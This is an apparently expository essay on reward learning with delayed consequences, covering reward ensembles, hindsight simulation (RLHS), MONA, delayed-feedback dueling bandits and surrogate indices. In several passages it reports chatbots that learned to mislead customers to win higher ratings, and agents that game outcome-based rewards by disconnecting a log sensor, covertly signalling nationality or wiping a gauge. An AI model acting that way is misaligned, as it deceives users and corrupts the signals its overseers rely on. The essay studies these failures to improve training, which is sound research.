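More importantly, this reward model trains on numerical ratings rather than comparisons. Its intervals also reflect how much ratings vary for similar responses, so they don't isolate the uncertainty that more labels would remove. The abstract reports less reward hacking, but the published results cover only predictions on fixed datasets, and Pan and colleagues leave broader tests during policy training to future work. The 90% guarantee assumes that new examples resemble the held-out ones, but an agent in training can produce behaviour unlike them.

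### A breakdown that nobody has labelled

An ensemble is most useful for late consequences when the engineers have recorded the late event but no judge has labelled it. Suppose all the labelled clips come from the first 15 steps and none shows a breakdown. The members give similar scores to servicing and quiet steps, but their scores for a breakdown depend on how each network happens to generalise. Three members might score it 3, 0 and −3.

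The average is 0, so an agent that uses it skips the service. The standard deviation is 3, a sign to the engineers that the average is unreliable. They can show judges some clips of breakdowns, and the ensemble members should then agree on a large penalty. Until then, a pessimistic agent could subtract one standard deviation and treat a breakdown as −3, which is enough to make servicing the better choice.

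But the spread measures how much the members differ, and the actual loss may be much larger. If only 15% of neglected machines break, the expected loss from skipping service is 0.45 under the pessimistic score, which is low enough that the agent skips it. The true expected loss is 1.5, so the agent should service the machine.

The warning also depends on the ensemble members generalising differently and on the ensemble being used to score the late state. If all three networks score an unfamiliar image like an ordinary quiet step, they will all give the breakdown a score near 0. If training episodes always stop at step 15, there is no breakdown to score.

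### Errors that all members share

Disagreement cannot reveal an error that all the members make. Suppose 100 judges compare the two opening clips and 73 choose skipping because they count only the rewards they see. Members trained on resampled labels will score skipping about 1 higher, give or take 0.2. With 10,000 labels and the same split, the spread shrinks to 0.02. If the engineers use these scores to rank actions, the ensemble will recommend the wrong action, and its members will agree more closely as labels are added.

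It is easy to mistake a difference in reward for a difference in value when reading any ensemble member's scores. Adding members, collecting more labels or improving calibration on held-out choices doesn't correct this mistake, because the held-out judges choose in the same way as the judges who labeled the training data.

A wrong preference model can also produce shared errors in the learned rewards. If all the members assume partial return, for example, they may all mistake a judge's forecast of a breakdown for a reward for servicing. Adding a member that assumes bootstrapped return might expose the error, because that member can separate the forecast from the reward. The resulting disagreement would show that the learned rewards depend on an assumption about judges, but not which assumption is right.

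A large spread does not always call for more labels either, since members can differ in ways that no comparison will ever settle.

### From steps to returns

Even when disagreement at each step is informative, it doesn't directly give the uncertainty of a return. If the reward at each of T steps has an error with standard deviation s, and the errors at any two steps have correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the total is

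$$s\sqrt{T + T(T-1)\rho}$$

With s = 0.1 and T = 200, it depends heavily on the correlation:

| Correlation between errors at different steps | Standard deviation of the total |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 |
| 0.01 | 2.4 |
| 0.1 | 6.5 |
| 1 | 20 |

Merk and colleagues combine the step-by-step spreads into a spread for a whole trajectory by assuming that errors at different steps are independent, so that they partly cancel. But a reward network usually makes similar errors on similar inputs, and consecutive steps of a neglected machine look much alike. If the errors are positively correlated, they cancel less, and the assumption makes the total look more certain than it is.

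Suppose the correct score is −1 for servicing and −10 for a breakdown. Three members score servicing correctly, but on each of the 99 steps after skipping, the first member's score is 0.1 too high, the second's is correct, and the third's is 0.1 too low. The standard deviation at each step is only 0.1. If the engineers assume independence across steps, they get a standard deviation of 1.0 for the total, which seems small next to the true gap of 9 between servicing and skipping. But the members predict returns of −0.1, −10 and −19.9 for skipping, so the first member ranks skipping above servicing.

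Engineers can measure an ensemble's disagreement about return without assuming how steps are correlated by adding up each member's rewards over the episode and then comparing the totals. To compare two actions, they should calculate the difference in return separately for each member, so that any error common to both episodes cancels. Disagreement measured this way still doesn't reveal errors that all the members share.

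Reward models for language models usually avoid this step because they give each response a single score. But if judges ignored a later loss when they rated the response, neither the score nor the ensemble's disagreement about it reflects that loss.

### Uncertainty about what happens next

Reward uncertainty is uncertainty about how bad a breakdown is. A dynamics model predicts the next state from the current state and action, so it can be used to predict whether skipping maintenance will lead to a breakdown. A value model predicts the return that will follow, which depends on both whether a breakdown happens and how bad it is.

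Suppose every member of a reward ensemble correctly assigns a breakdown a reward of −10, while three dynamics models put its probability at 5%, 15% and 40%. The expected losses from skipping service are then 0.5, 1.5 and 4, so whether servicing is worthwhile depends on which model is right, even though the reward ensemble shows no disagreement. More experience with neglected machines would help resolve this, but more comparisons of clips wouldn't. If the dynamics models all gave 15%, the outcome for any one machine would still be uncertain, but more data about the same kind of machine could not remove that randomness.

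Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, use ensembles for rewards, dynamics and values together. At each step, their planner imagines possible sequences of actions and looks for those with the highest

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t \left( \mu^r_t + \lambda_r \sigma^r_t + \lambda_d \sigma^d_t \right) + \gamma^H \left( \mu^q_H + \lambda_q \sigma^q_H \right)$$

Here μ is an ensemble's average prediction and σ is its uncertainty. The letters r, d and q stand for reward, dynamics and value. The weights λ set the size of each exploration bonus, and the software adjusts them during training. H is the number of steps the planner looks ahead. The agent carries out only the first action of the best plan, then plans again.

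The value term is essential for late consequences. Nabail and colleagues report tests with horizons of 7 to 11 steps, so a planner like theirs would not reach the machine's breakdown at step 20. It would have to rely on the value ensemble to assign a lower value to a neglected machine at the end of the horizon. Each value model learns from the rewards predicted by the matching member of the reward ensemble, so disagreement about how bad a breakdown is can carry back to earlier states. In their theoretical analysis, the researchers assume that value uncertainty is proportional to the accumulated uncertainty about rewards and dynamics.

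They tested the method on ten simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening a door or a drawer, with a program as the judge. The table shows the average success rate over the course of training, so faster learning raises the score:

| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Complete method | 76.1% |
| Without reward uncertainty | 75.5% |
| Without value uncertainty | 74.3% |
| Without dynamics uncertainty | 69.8% |
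| Without optimistic choice of comparisons | 69.3% |
| Without any of these | 62.6% |

Removing reward uncertainty from the planner made almost no difference, while removing dynamics uncertainty lowered performance by more than six percentage points. But the reward ensemble also helped choose which pairs of clips to compare, favouring those with high predicted rewards and high uncertainty, and removing this part lowered performance the most. Results on single tasks varied a lot between runs, so the small differences in the table may be due to chance. RUNE, an earlier method that gives an exploration bonus for reward uncertainty alone and has no dynamics model, averaged 60.8%.

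Nabail and colleagues also prove that the total shortfall from the best policy grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The proof assumes that uncertainty estimates are accurate and that value errors don't build up too quickly. They acknowledge that the neural-network ensembles used in practice may not meet the theory's assumptions.

All three bonuses make the agent seek out uncertainty, which suits a simulated arm that can safely fail. For a real machine, the same ensembles could support a pessimistic planner that subtracts the uncertainty terms from the estimated reward. In the example with breakdown probabilities of 5%, 15% and 40%, the expected loss from skipping service averages 2 with a standard deviation of 1.8. An optimistic planner that adds one standard deviation to the reward estimates a loss of 0.2 and skips the service, while a pessimistic planner that subtracts one estimates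 a loss of 3.8 and services the machine.

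## Showing judges the outcome before they compare

An ensemble can't expose a mistake that every judge makes, and judges who answer before the outcome arrives may all make the same bad prediction. Engineers can avoid relying on that prediction by showing judges what happened, or a simulation of what would happen, before asking which option was better. Liang and colleagues developed this idea for chatbots, whose advice can influence the judge's prediction.

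### Why foresight rewards raised expectations

In their model, a person talks to an AI system, then acts, and only then experiences the consequences. Let z be the person's state of mind when the conversation ends, and let s be the state of the world, including facts the person may not know. EU(s, z) is the discounted reward the person can expect from then on, given what someone in that state of mind will do. Foresight value and hindsight value average this quantity over different beliefs about the world:

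$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\left[ EU(s, z) \right], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^W}\left[ EU(s, z) \right]$$

The person's belief b depends on z, so the conversation can change it. The belief $P^W$ comes from a world model, a program that predicts outcomes. Engineers can keep this belief independent of the chatbot's claims by leaving the conversation out of the model's input. The conversation then affects hindsight value only through what the person goes on to do.

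Suppose a neglected machine is certain to break, but its owner thinks the chance is 50%. The owner consults two chatbots. One explains the danger, and the other says the machine is running well and needs nothing. The owner believes whichever chatbot they are talking to.

| Advice | What the owner does | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the danger | Services | −1 | −1 |
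| Says all is well | Skips | 0 | −10 |

When the owner compares foresight values, they prefer the reassuring chatbot 73% of the time. Left alone, the same owner would have preferred servicing 98% of the time. A chatbot that also promised the machine would run better without a service would score even higher. With hindsight, the owner prefers the honest chatbot more than 99.9% of the time.

Training can make this error worse because it reinforces whatever raises the judge's expectations, whereas the error of a judge who knows nothing about breakdowns is fixed.

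### Simulated customers

Liang and colleagues call their method Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, or RLHS. It collects each comparison in four steps:

1. A simulated customer talks to the chatbots of two stores.
2. The customer decides whether to buy one of three items or nothing.
3. A world model simulates the result, such as whether the item meets the customer's requirement.
4. The customer says which store gave the better service.

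Training on immediate feedback skips the third step. Liang and colleagues tested both versions on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. Each option had a price and eight features, which the chatbot could see but the customer had to ask about. They collected 11,000 comparisons per task, including 1,000 for validation, and kept 1,200 other scenarios for testing. The chatbots were two fairly small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B acted as both the customer and the world model.

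Utility was 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the purchase did not meet the requirement. Otherwise it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. A customer who paid $1,860 for a television when a suitable one cost $1,438 would score 0.77.

The table gives the shopping results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction also scaled from −1 to 1. PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, trains the chatbot using a reward model, while Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains it without one.

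| Training | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Customers who used chatbots trained on immediate feedback were almost perfectly satisfied, but would have been better off buying nothing. PPO did more harm than DPO, perhaps because it keeps generating new conversations, which gives it more chances to find claims that please customers. With Llama-3-8B, immediate feedback also raised satisfaction and lowered utility for restaurants and courses, while hindsight feedback raised utility.

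The table covers partial hindsight, where customers learned only about the item they had bought. Satisfaction and utility agreed more closely with full hindsight, where customers also learned about the items they hadn't bought.

The difference matters because partial hindsight can hide bad advice. A chatbot trained on partial hindsight told a customer who wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks that only the $950 model had them, when a $770 model had them too. The customer bought the expensive one, found that the racks did adjust, and had no reason to complain. Similarly, an owner who follows advice to service a machine that would never have broken sees it run smoothly and never learns that the service was unnecessary.

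The researchers then ran the shopping chatbots on standard tests of truthfulness and privacy, with no further training:

| Test | Before training | Immediate feedback | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, spotting false answers | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| HaluEval, spotting false summaries | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| TrustLLM, avoiding false statements | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| TrustLLM, sycophancy (lower is better) | 0.685 | 0.700 | 0.667 |
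| TrustLLM, refusing to reveal private data | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

Hindsight also beat immediate feedback on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. On HaluEval, hindsight barely improved on the original model, and most of the gap between the two methods arose because immediate feedback made the model worse. The gains on TrustLLM are larger, though it isn't obvious why training a model to sell televisions would make it more careful with private data.

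### Human shoppers

Most of the judges in this work were language models, so the studies with people matter a lot. Liang and colleagues recruited 200 participants, 20 for each of ten shopping scenarios, and assigned half to a chatbot trained on immediate feedback and half to one trained on partial hindsight. Participants received a requirement, questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item, which gave the regret rate.

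| Measure | Immediate feedback | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' first ratings are nearly the same, but their second ratings differ by more than a point. This is good evidence that people change their ratings when they learn what they have bought. The stakes were low, though. The study took about five minutes, nobody spent their own money, and the outcome was a message on a screen.

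In a separate study, 30 people judged each of ten scenarios, and the majority agreed with the language model's choice of store in all ten. The model's purchasing decisions matched people's 95% of the time. Ten scenarios are too few to estimate agreement on store choice precisely, since a judge that agreed with the majority only 74% of the time would still match it in all ten about once in twenty attempts.

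Independent replications are hard to find. The closest is *Machine Bullshit* (2025), which reports that training on immediate feedback made models more indifferent to the truth. But it tests models that Liang and colleagues had already trained, so it extends the finding to other measures without showing that a new training run would reproduce it.

### How much of the future the judge must see

Liang and colleagues also prove a result about judges who see the first N steps after the conversation. Suppose that rewards always lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, that γ is below 1, and that judges choose by the Bradley–Terry rule. The difference in return that such a judge acts on then differs from the true long-run difference by at most

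$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

The error shrinks towards 0 as N grows, so with enough hindsight the judge chooses almost as if the whole future were visible. The number of steps needed depends heavily on γ. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −10 and 0, the error can be as large as 810 after 20 steps of hindsight, and it takes nearly 700 steps to guarantee an error below 1. The bound is this large because it allows for a loss of 10 at every later step. For the machine, 20 steps are enough because nothing happens after the breakdown.

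Seeing slightly further ahead can even make a judgment worse. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026), a model scored 2,849 actions from 167 task attempts, given different amounts of the later record. In one task, the agent had to heat a mug and put it in a cabinet, but it put the mug away cold and had to take it out again. Given only the immediate result of each action, the model scored putting the cold mug away at 0.90 and opening the microwave at 0.18. The score for opening the microwave rose to 0.66 once the record included heating the mug, and to 0.76 with the full record. Similarly, skipping looks like a success to a judge who sees only that the machine is running at step 1.

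Showing judges the outcome may improve their judgments without improving the agent trained on them. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (2026) compared training a small language model with and without outcome information in the scoring of each step. The model solved 77 of 128 tasks before training. After six updates, it solved 70 with the information and 72 without. The results showed no sign of a benefit from the information, though one short run can't rule out a useful effect.

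### Errors in the simulated outcome

The theorem assumes that the judge sees real outcomes. For simulated outcomes, Liang and colleagues argue instead that the chatbot gains nothing by distorting the customer's expectations, because any errors in the world model don't depend on what the chatbot tells the customer. They tested this by replacing the large world model with the chatbot's own, much smaller model. Under PPO, utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from immediate feedback.

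This is a fair reply to the worry about deception, but a chatbot can still benefit from a fixed error in the world model. If the model leaves out breakdowns, it will show every neglected machine running without trouble to step 100. Judges will then prefer the advice to skip the service in 73% of comparisons, just as they would without hindsight. More generally, training will favour advice that leads to outcomes the world model predicts to be better than they really are.

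The shopping simulator's task was also easy. The delay was one decision long, and the main question was whether a listed item had a listed feature. A machine simulator would have to get twenty steps right, and with a 97% chance of being right at each step, it would do so only 54% of the time. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a world model may not capture longer processes with several stages, and they suggest simulations that adapt to the user and the situation.

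### Good luck and good advice

Judges who see outcomes can also favor bad advice that happened to turn out well. Suppose 15% of neglected machines break, so skipping service costs 1.5 on average and servicing is the better advice. The judge sees one outcome for each piece of advice. In 85% of cases the neglected machine survives, and the judge prefers the advice to skip with probability 0.73. In the other 15% it breaks, and the judge almost always prefers the advice to service. The advice to service therefore wins only 38% of the comparisons. A reward model fitted to these labels will rank the wrong advice higher, with more confidence as labels are added.

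The averaging fails because each breakdown counts as only one win for servicing, however expensive it is. A judge who predicted the average losses correctly without seeing any outcomes would choose servicing 62% of the time, so showing judges the outcome works worse here than relying on accurate predictions. The shopping tests couldn't reveal this problem because a television either has 8K resolution or doesn't.

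Engineers can remedy this in simulation, though not in reality, by running the world model a hundred times and showing the judge that 15 machines broke. A judge who weighs all hundred outcomes compares an average of −1.5 for skipping service with −1 for servicing, and prefers servicing 62% of the time. But the preference then depends more on the world model's probabilities. If only five machines in a hundred broke in the simulator, skipping would look better.

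Model judges may be especially prone to rewarding luck. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists "fallacy oversight" among their known biases, meaning that they may ignore errors in the reasoning and consider only whether the final result is correct. Asking judges to rate the decision instead of the outcome, as the regret model assumes they do, would avoid this problem if they could do it, but seeing the outcome may make that harder.

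### When outcomes can be manipulated

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) respond directly to Liang and colleagues and argue for keeping foresight. They are concerned about multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent uses an early action to set up a later reward it doesn't deserve. For example, a maintenance agent rated by its breakdown log could disconnect the sensor that writes the log. Under their method, the agent maximises only its current reward, which includes an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The estimate must not depend on what happens afterwards. If the overseer sees no good reason to disconnect the sensor, the agent gets no credit for doing so, even if the log is later empty.

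One experiment tested what happens when the reward depends on outcomes again. An agent had to rewrite loan applications without revealing the applicant's nationality, even though nationality helped predict the correct decision. When its reward depended on the results of a second, fixed model's decisions, the agent learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries. It didn't do this when its reward came from a model's rating of the summary itself. The second model was a kind of simulation, and the agent influenced it through the text it wrote. Simulated customers also read a chatbot's text, so simulating outcomes isn't a complete defence.

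Farquhar and colleagues concede that their method doesn't prevent a system from misleading the judge in a single step, the failure Liang and colleagues set out to fix. They also don't recommend it for current systems. The choice between the two methods therefore depends on whether the judge's expectations or the record of what happened is easier to corrupt in a particular task. For a chatbot selling televisions, the expectations are surely easier to corrupt. An agent with access to the machine's sensors could corrupt the record.

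### Asking real users again later

Instead of simulating outcomes, researchers can go back to the people who took the advice. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension that prompts people to rate a conversation with a chatbot. It then monitors their Gmail for a related message, such as a booking confirmation, and prompts them to rate the conversation again. In a two-week trial with eight people, 71 of 182 recorded conversations received a second rating, on average 44 hours after the first.

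| Quality | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | above 0.1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | 0.045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | above 0.1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | 0.068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | 0.083 |

Every quality moved in the unfavourable direction, but only the change in trust was statistically significant. With five independent tests, at least one would reach significance by chance more than a fifth of the time. All 29 changes in clarity were downward, but the result was still not significant, presumably because only a few people made them.

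The interviews help explain the changes. One participant had confidently repeated a chatbot's description of a workplace policy to colleagues before learning that the policy had been repealed. Another raised their ratings after reading several papers on the subject. But an email is weak evidence that anyone acted on the advice, and 69% of the recorded conversations were about homework. Gebreegziabher and colleagues also can't separate better judgment from hindsight bias, the tendency to think afterwards that the result was obvious. They collected ratings of single conversations and didn't train a model on them.

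Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) had far more data for *Who's in Charge?* but never asked anyone twice. They classified over 500,000 conversations in which users of the chatbot Claude had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs, values or actions got more approval than average. Approval was well below average when users appeared to have acted against their own values, for example by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. This is partly because the classifier used expressions of regret to identify these cases. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, also warns that people who click may not be typical users.

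The exception was users who had adopted false beliefs and appeared to act on them, who still rated their conversations above average. Waiting for the outcome helps only if the person recognises it as bad. For example, an owner who blames the breakdown on a faulty part will keep recommending the chatbot that advised against the service.

Sharma and colleagues also checked whether a reward model had picked up users' taste for such responses. They used one trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers to choose the best of up to 32 responses to each of 360 artificial prompts. This barely changed the share of risky responses. So preferences expressed in the moment don't have to do as much damage as they did in the shopping experiments, but this reward model didn't correct for them.

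In longer studies with people, immediate reactions were also a poor guide to later effects. In a month-long experiment, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), chatbots that sought a relationship with the user improved people's mood during conversations but not their psychological health over the month. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 2,302 people in Britain. Three quarters of those who discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o followed its advice, but their well-being didn't improve. The researchers followed up after two weeks and relied on participants' own reports, according to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*. Neither study asked people to choose between two responses, so the results can't replace preference labels.

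People may also rate advice highly even if it didn't affect their decision. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had people discuss a charitable donation with a chatbot, with another person or with nobody. Participants rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations were much the same in all three groups. If advice didn't change what people did, a later outcome is weak evidence of its quality.

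Collecting labels this way would be slow. At the rate of the browser trial, it would take about 1,240 people two weeks to re-rate 11,000 conversations. More participants drop out when the delay is longer. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) contacted 1,182 chatbot users again after about a year, and only 439 completed the second survey.

Pairwise comparison adds a difficulty because a person can follow only one of two conflicting pieces of advice. An owner who services a machine never finds out what would have happened without the service. To show judges both outcomes, engineers would have to pair that owner with one who skipped the service, though the two may differ in luck, or simulate the outcome that never happened.

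## Learning while the outcomes are still pending

An owner who doesn't trust simulated outcomes has to wait for real ones. Suppose the owner starts two new machines at every step, services one and leaves the other alone. A judge can't properly compare the first pair until step 20, when the neglected machine breaks. By then the owner has started twenty pairs, and the learner has had to make all those decisions without any labels. The twenty neglected machines will cost 180 more than serviced ones would have.

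### Dueling bandits

The standard model of this situation is the dueling bandit. A bandit problem, named after slot machines, is a repeated choice among options whose quality the learner doesn't know. In the dueling version the learner picks two of K options in each round and finds out only which one won. Yi, Kang and Li (2024), in *Biased Dueling Bandits with Stochastic Delayed Feedback*, write $\mu_{ij}$ for the probability that option i beats option j, and assume that option 1 beats every other option more than half the time. The shortfall of option i is $\Delta_i = \mu_{1i} - \tfrac12$. If the learner picks options $u_t$ and $v_t$ in round t, its cumulative regret over T rounds is

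$$R(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\Delta_{u_t} + \Delta_{v_t}}{2}$$

This quantity measures what the learner loses while it is still finding out which option is best, so it differs from the regret of a clip. The learner loses nothing in a round only if it compares the best option with itself, and it learns nothing from that comparison.

### When silence counts as an answer

Yi and colleagues study systems that record a 1 when the first option wins and a 0 otherwise, even if the label hasn't arrived yet. Online shops often work this way because they can't tell whether a customer who hasn't bought anything has decided against it or is still thinking. The paper cites data from an advertising company in which half of the responses arrived within 24 hours and 13% took two weeks.

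Suppose the first option wins 80 of 100 comparisons, but only 40% of the labels have arrived and the rest are recorded as zeros. The log then contains 32 ones and 68 zeros, so the better option appears to lose by more than two to one.

Their main algorithm, RUCB-Delay, corrects for this if the engineers know $\tau_d$, the probability that a label arrives within d rounds:

1. It counts each past comparison as a fraction, equal to the chance that its label would have arrived by now. The 100 comparisons count as 40.
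2. It divides the recorded wins by that count, which gives 32/40, or the correct 80%.
3. It adds a margin for uncertainty. With 40% of labels in, the margin is 2.5 times as wide as it would be with all of them.
4. It picks an option that could beat all the others according to these optimistic estimates, then uses the same estimates to choose an opponent.

The learner gives up on a label after M rounds. The bound on its expected regret includes a fixed term proportional to $MK^2$, and the part that keeps growing with the number of rounds is

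$$O\left( \sum_{j=2}^{K} \frac{\alpha \log T}{\tau_1^2\, \Delta_j^2} \right)$$

where α sets the width of the margin. Logarithmic growth is as good as it gets without delays. But $\tau_1$ is the chance that a label arrives within a single round, which for the machine is 0, so the bound guarantees nothing there. It is also very loose. In the experiments the average delay was 100 rounds, which makes $1/\tau_1^2$ equal to 10,000, and the algorithm still learned well.

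A second algorithm, MRR-DB-Delay, needs only the average delay $E[D]$. It plays all remaining pairs equally often, drops any option that clearly loses to another, and repeats this with a smaller margin. Up to a constant factor, each inferior option $i$ adds at most $K\left(\log(T\Delta_i^2)/\Delta_i + E[D]\right)$ to the regret. The first term is present even without delays. For the machine, the average delay is 20 rounds, so the bound is finite.

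Yi and colleagues ran both algorithms for up to 200,000 rounds on six sets of preferences, including people's choices among types of sushi, their choices among cars, and the results of tennis matches. RUCB-Delay had the lowest regret on all but the tennis data. The original algorithm without the correction never settled on the best option in any of the six, even though it updated its records whenever a late label arrived.

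### How long to wait for a label

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback*, describe each option by d features and let its reward be a weighted sum of them, or the output of a neural network. Choices follow the Bradley–Terry rule. M is again the longest the learner waits, in rounds, and ρ is the probability that a label arrives within that time, which the engineers are assumed to know. The learner minimises

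$$-\sum_s \left[\, w_s y_s \log p_s + (1 - w_s y_s) \log (1 - p_s) \,\right]$$

plus a term that keeps the feature weights small. Here $p_s$ is the predicted probability that the first option wins round s, and $y_s$ is 1 if it does. The weight $w_s$ is 1/ρ if the label has arrived in time and 0 otherwise. A missing label still counts as a win for the second option, but each reported win for the first counts 1/ρ times, and the two errors cancel on average. If ρ is 0.5 and the first option wins 80% of the time, 100 comparisons produce 40 reported wins, which count as 80.

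Leaving out the missing labels would also give 80%, because the first option won 40 of the 50 comparisons that came back. This works whenever the delay is unrelated to the answer. Wang and colleagues nevertheless report that their method had lower regret than a version that leaves out pending labels, both in simulations and in a search for good prompts across 29 language tasks. In the simulations, at least, the delays were random, so the gain can't come from removing a bias in the labels that had arrived. Filling in the pending labels with the model's own predictions also did worse than their method, because the model then learned from its own mistakes.

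For the version with weighted features, their regret bound, ignoring logarithms, is

$$\frac{\sqrt{d} + M}{\rho\,\kappa}\; d\sqrt{T}$$

where κ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the relevant range. Halving ρ doubles the bound, because larger weights magnify the noise in each label. Once M is large compared with √d, doubling M nearly doubles the bound as well. The reason is that some labels from the last M rounds are still on their way, although the weights treat those rounds as complete.

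A longer wait raises M but also ρ, so the engineers face a trade-off. Suppose each pending label has a 5% chance of arriving in any round, so that the average delay is 20 rounds, and there are 20 features:

| Longest wait M | Labels that arrive in time, ρ | (√d + M) / ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 109 |
| 10 | 40% | 36 |
| 20 | 64% | 38 |
| 100 | 99% | 105 |

The bound is lowest at a wait of about 12 rounds, which discards more than half of the labels. No such compromise is possible for the machine. Every label takes exactly 20 rounds to arrive, so ρ is 0 for any shorter wait and 1 for any wait of 20 rounds or more.

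An engineer shouldn't choose M by this formula alone, because the multiplication by M may not be an unavoidable effect of delay. *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays* (Oh, 2026) proves a bound for dueling bandits that adds the delay to √T. With an average delay of 20 rounds and T = 10,000, and leaving constants aside, the bound rises from 100 to 120 instead of being multiplied by something like 20. Oh's learner uses only the labels that have arrived and gives less weight to observations that look unreliable. *Delayed Feedback in Generalised Linear Bandits Revisited* (Howson, Pike-Burke and Filippi, 2022) had already found a delay penalty that doesn't grow with the number of rounds, for numerical rewards instead of comparisons.

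### Bad news that arrives first

These corrections fail if the delay depends on the outcome, which is likely with machines. Suppose 15% of neglected machines break at step 20, and the owner learns only at step 100 that the others have survived. If a neglected machine survives, judges who follow the Bradley–Terry rule still choose the serviced one 27% of the time, because servicing costs only 1 more. At step 50, 15 of a hundred pairs that started together have labels, practically all in favour of servicing, and the other 85 are pending.

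| Treatment of the 85 pending labels | Apparent win rate of servicing |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 100% |
| Count them as wins for skipping | 15% |
| Count them as wins for skipping, but weight arrived labels by 1/0.15 | 100% |
| Wait until step 100, when servicing also wins 23 of the 85 late labels | 38% |

Counting pending labels as wins for skipping gives less than half the final figure, and the other two shortcuts make servicing look unbeatable. Correcting the early labels would require both the number of missing labels and the time each kind of outcome takes to arrive.

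*Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay* (Schlisselberg, Zhang and Mansour, 2026) shows that learning is harder in principle when the delay depends on the loss, at least for numerical losses. A delay independent of the loss adds roughly the longest average delay of any option to the regret. If the delay depends on the loss and the options have n features, this penalty can be √n times as large, and no algorithm avoids that factor.

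### What a bandit leaves out

In all these models, a choice has no effect on the situations the learner faces later. That fits an owner who starts new machines at every step, but not one who repeatedly decides whether to service the same machine. In the second case, a breakdown at step 20 depends on the whole series of decisions, but a bandit model links it to only one of them.

Some bandit methods take a description of the current situation as input, but they don't account for how their actions affect later situations. Such a learner could learn to run a badly worn machine slowly, but its objective would not reward preventing the wear. Bandit methods can therefore handle labels that arrive late, but an engineer still needs reinforcement learning, or judges with foresight, to account for a decision's later consequences.

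### Predicting the breakdown from a gauge

The owner can act sooner if something visible early predicts what will happen. Cancer researchers use tumour size in this way, because survival takes years to observe. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measures into one prediction of the late outcome. They need two datasets. A trial records who received the treatment and what the early measures S were. Older records contain the same early measures and the late outcome Y, but don't have to say who was treated. The surrogate index is the average late outcome for each value of the early measures in the older records,

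$$\mu(s) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid S = s\,]$$

and the estimated effect of the treatment is the difference in the average index between the treated and untreated groups.

Suppose the machine has a wear gauge, and in the older records each point of wear at step 4 is associated with later losses of 2. In a new trial, the gauge reads 0 at step 4 on serviced machines and 5 on neglected ones. The index predicts later losses of 0 for the serviced machines and 10 for the neglected ones, so servicing is ahead by 9 after subtracting its cost of 1. The owner has this estimate sixteen steps before anything breaks.

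The calculation assumes that the two groups in the trial were alike to begin with, and that wear means the same for the machines in the trial as for those in the records. Its most demanding assumption is surrogacy: the early measures must carry all of the treatment's effect on the late outcome. In symbols, with W for the treatment,

$$Y \perp W \mid S$$

Once the owner has read the gauge, learning whether someone serviced the machine must not change the prediction. (The full version also allows for facts recorded before the treatment, such as the machine's age.)

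Surrogacy fails if a service also replaces a seal whose wear the gauge doesn't measure. If worn seals cause 4 of the 10 in losses, neglected machines read 3 instead of 5 and the index leaves out those 4. The error is worse if an agent wipes the gauge back to 0, because the index then counts a loss of 10 as prevented even though the machine still breaks. Athey and colleagues give a similar example, in which clicks on informative adverts predict purchases but clicks on clickbait don't. Measuring the time people spend on the seller's website as well as clicks would reduce the error.

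A hidden common cause can also bias the index. If careful owners both oil their machines and run them gently, low wear looks more protective in the older records than it is. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that such confounding can hide a change that raises short-term engagement but lowers long-term retention.

The two datasets can't show any of this, since neither contains both the treatment and the late outcome. Athey and colleagues could check their method because they had nine years of results from a job-training programme in California. They set aside Riverside's long-term results and predicted them from early employment, earnings and welfare payments, using three other sites as the older records. The true effect was a rise of 6.4 percentage points in average employment over 36 quarters.

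| Quarters of early data | Effect on employment so far | Effect predicted by the index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

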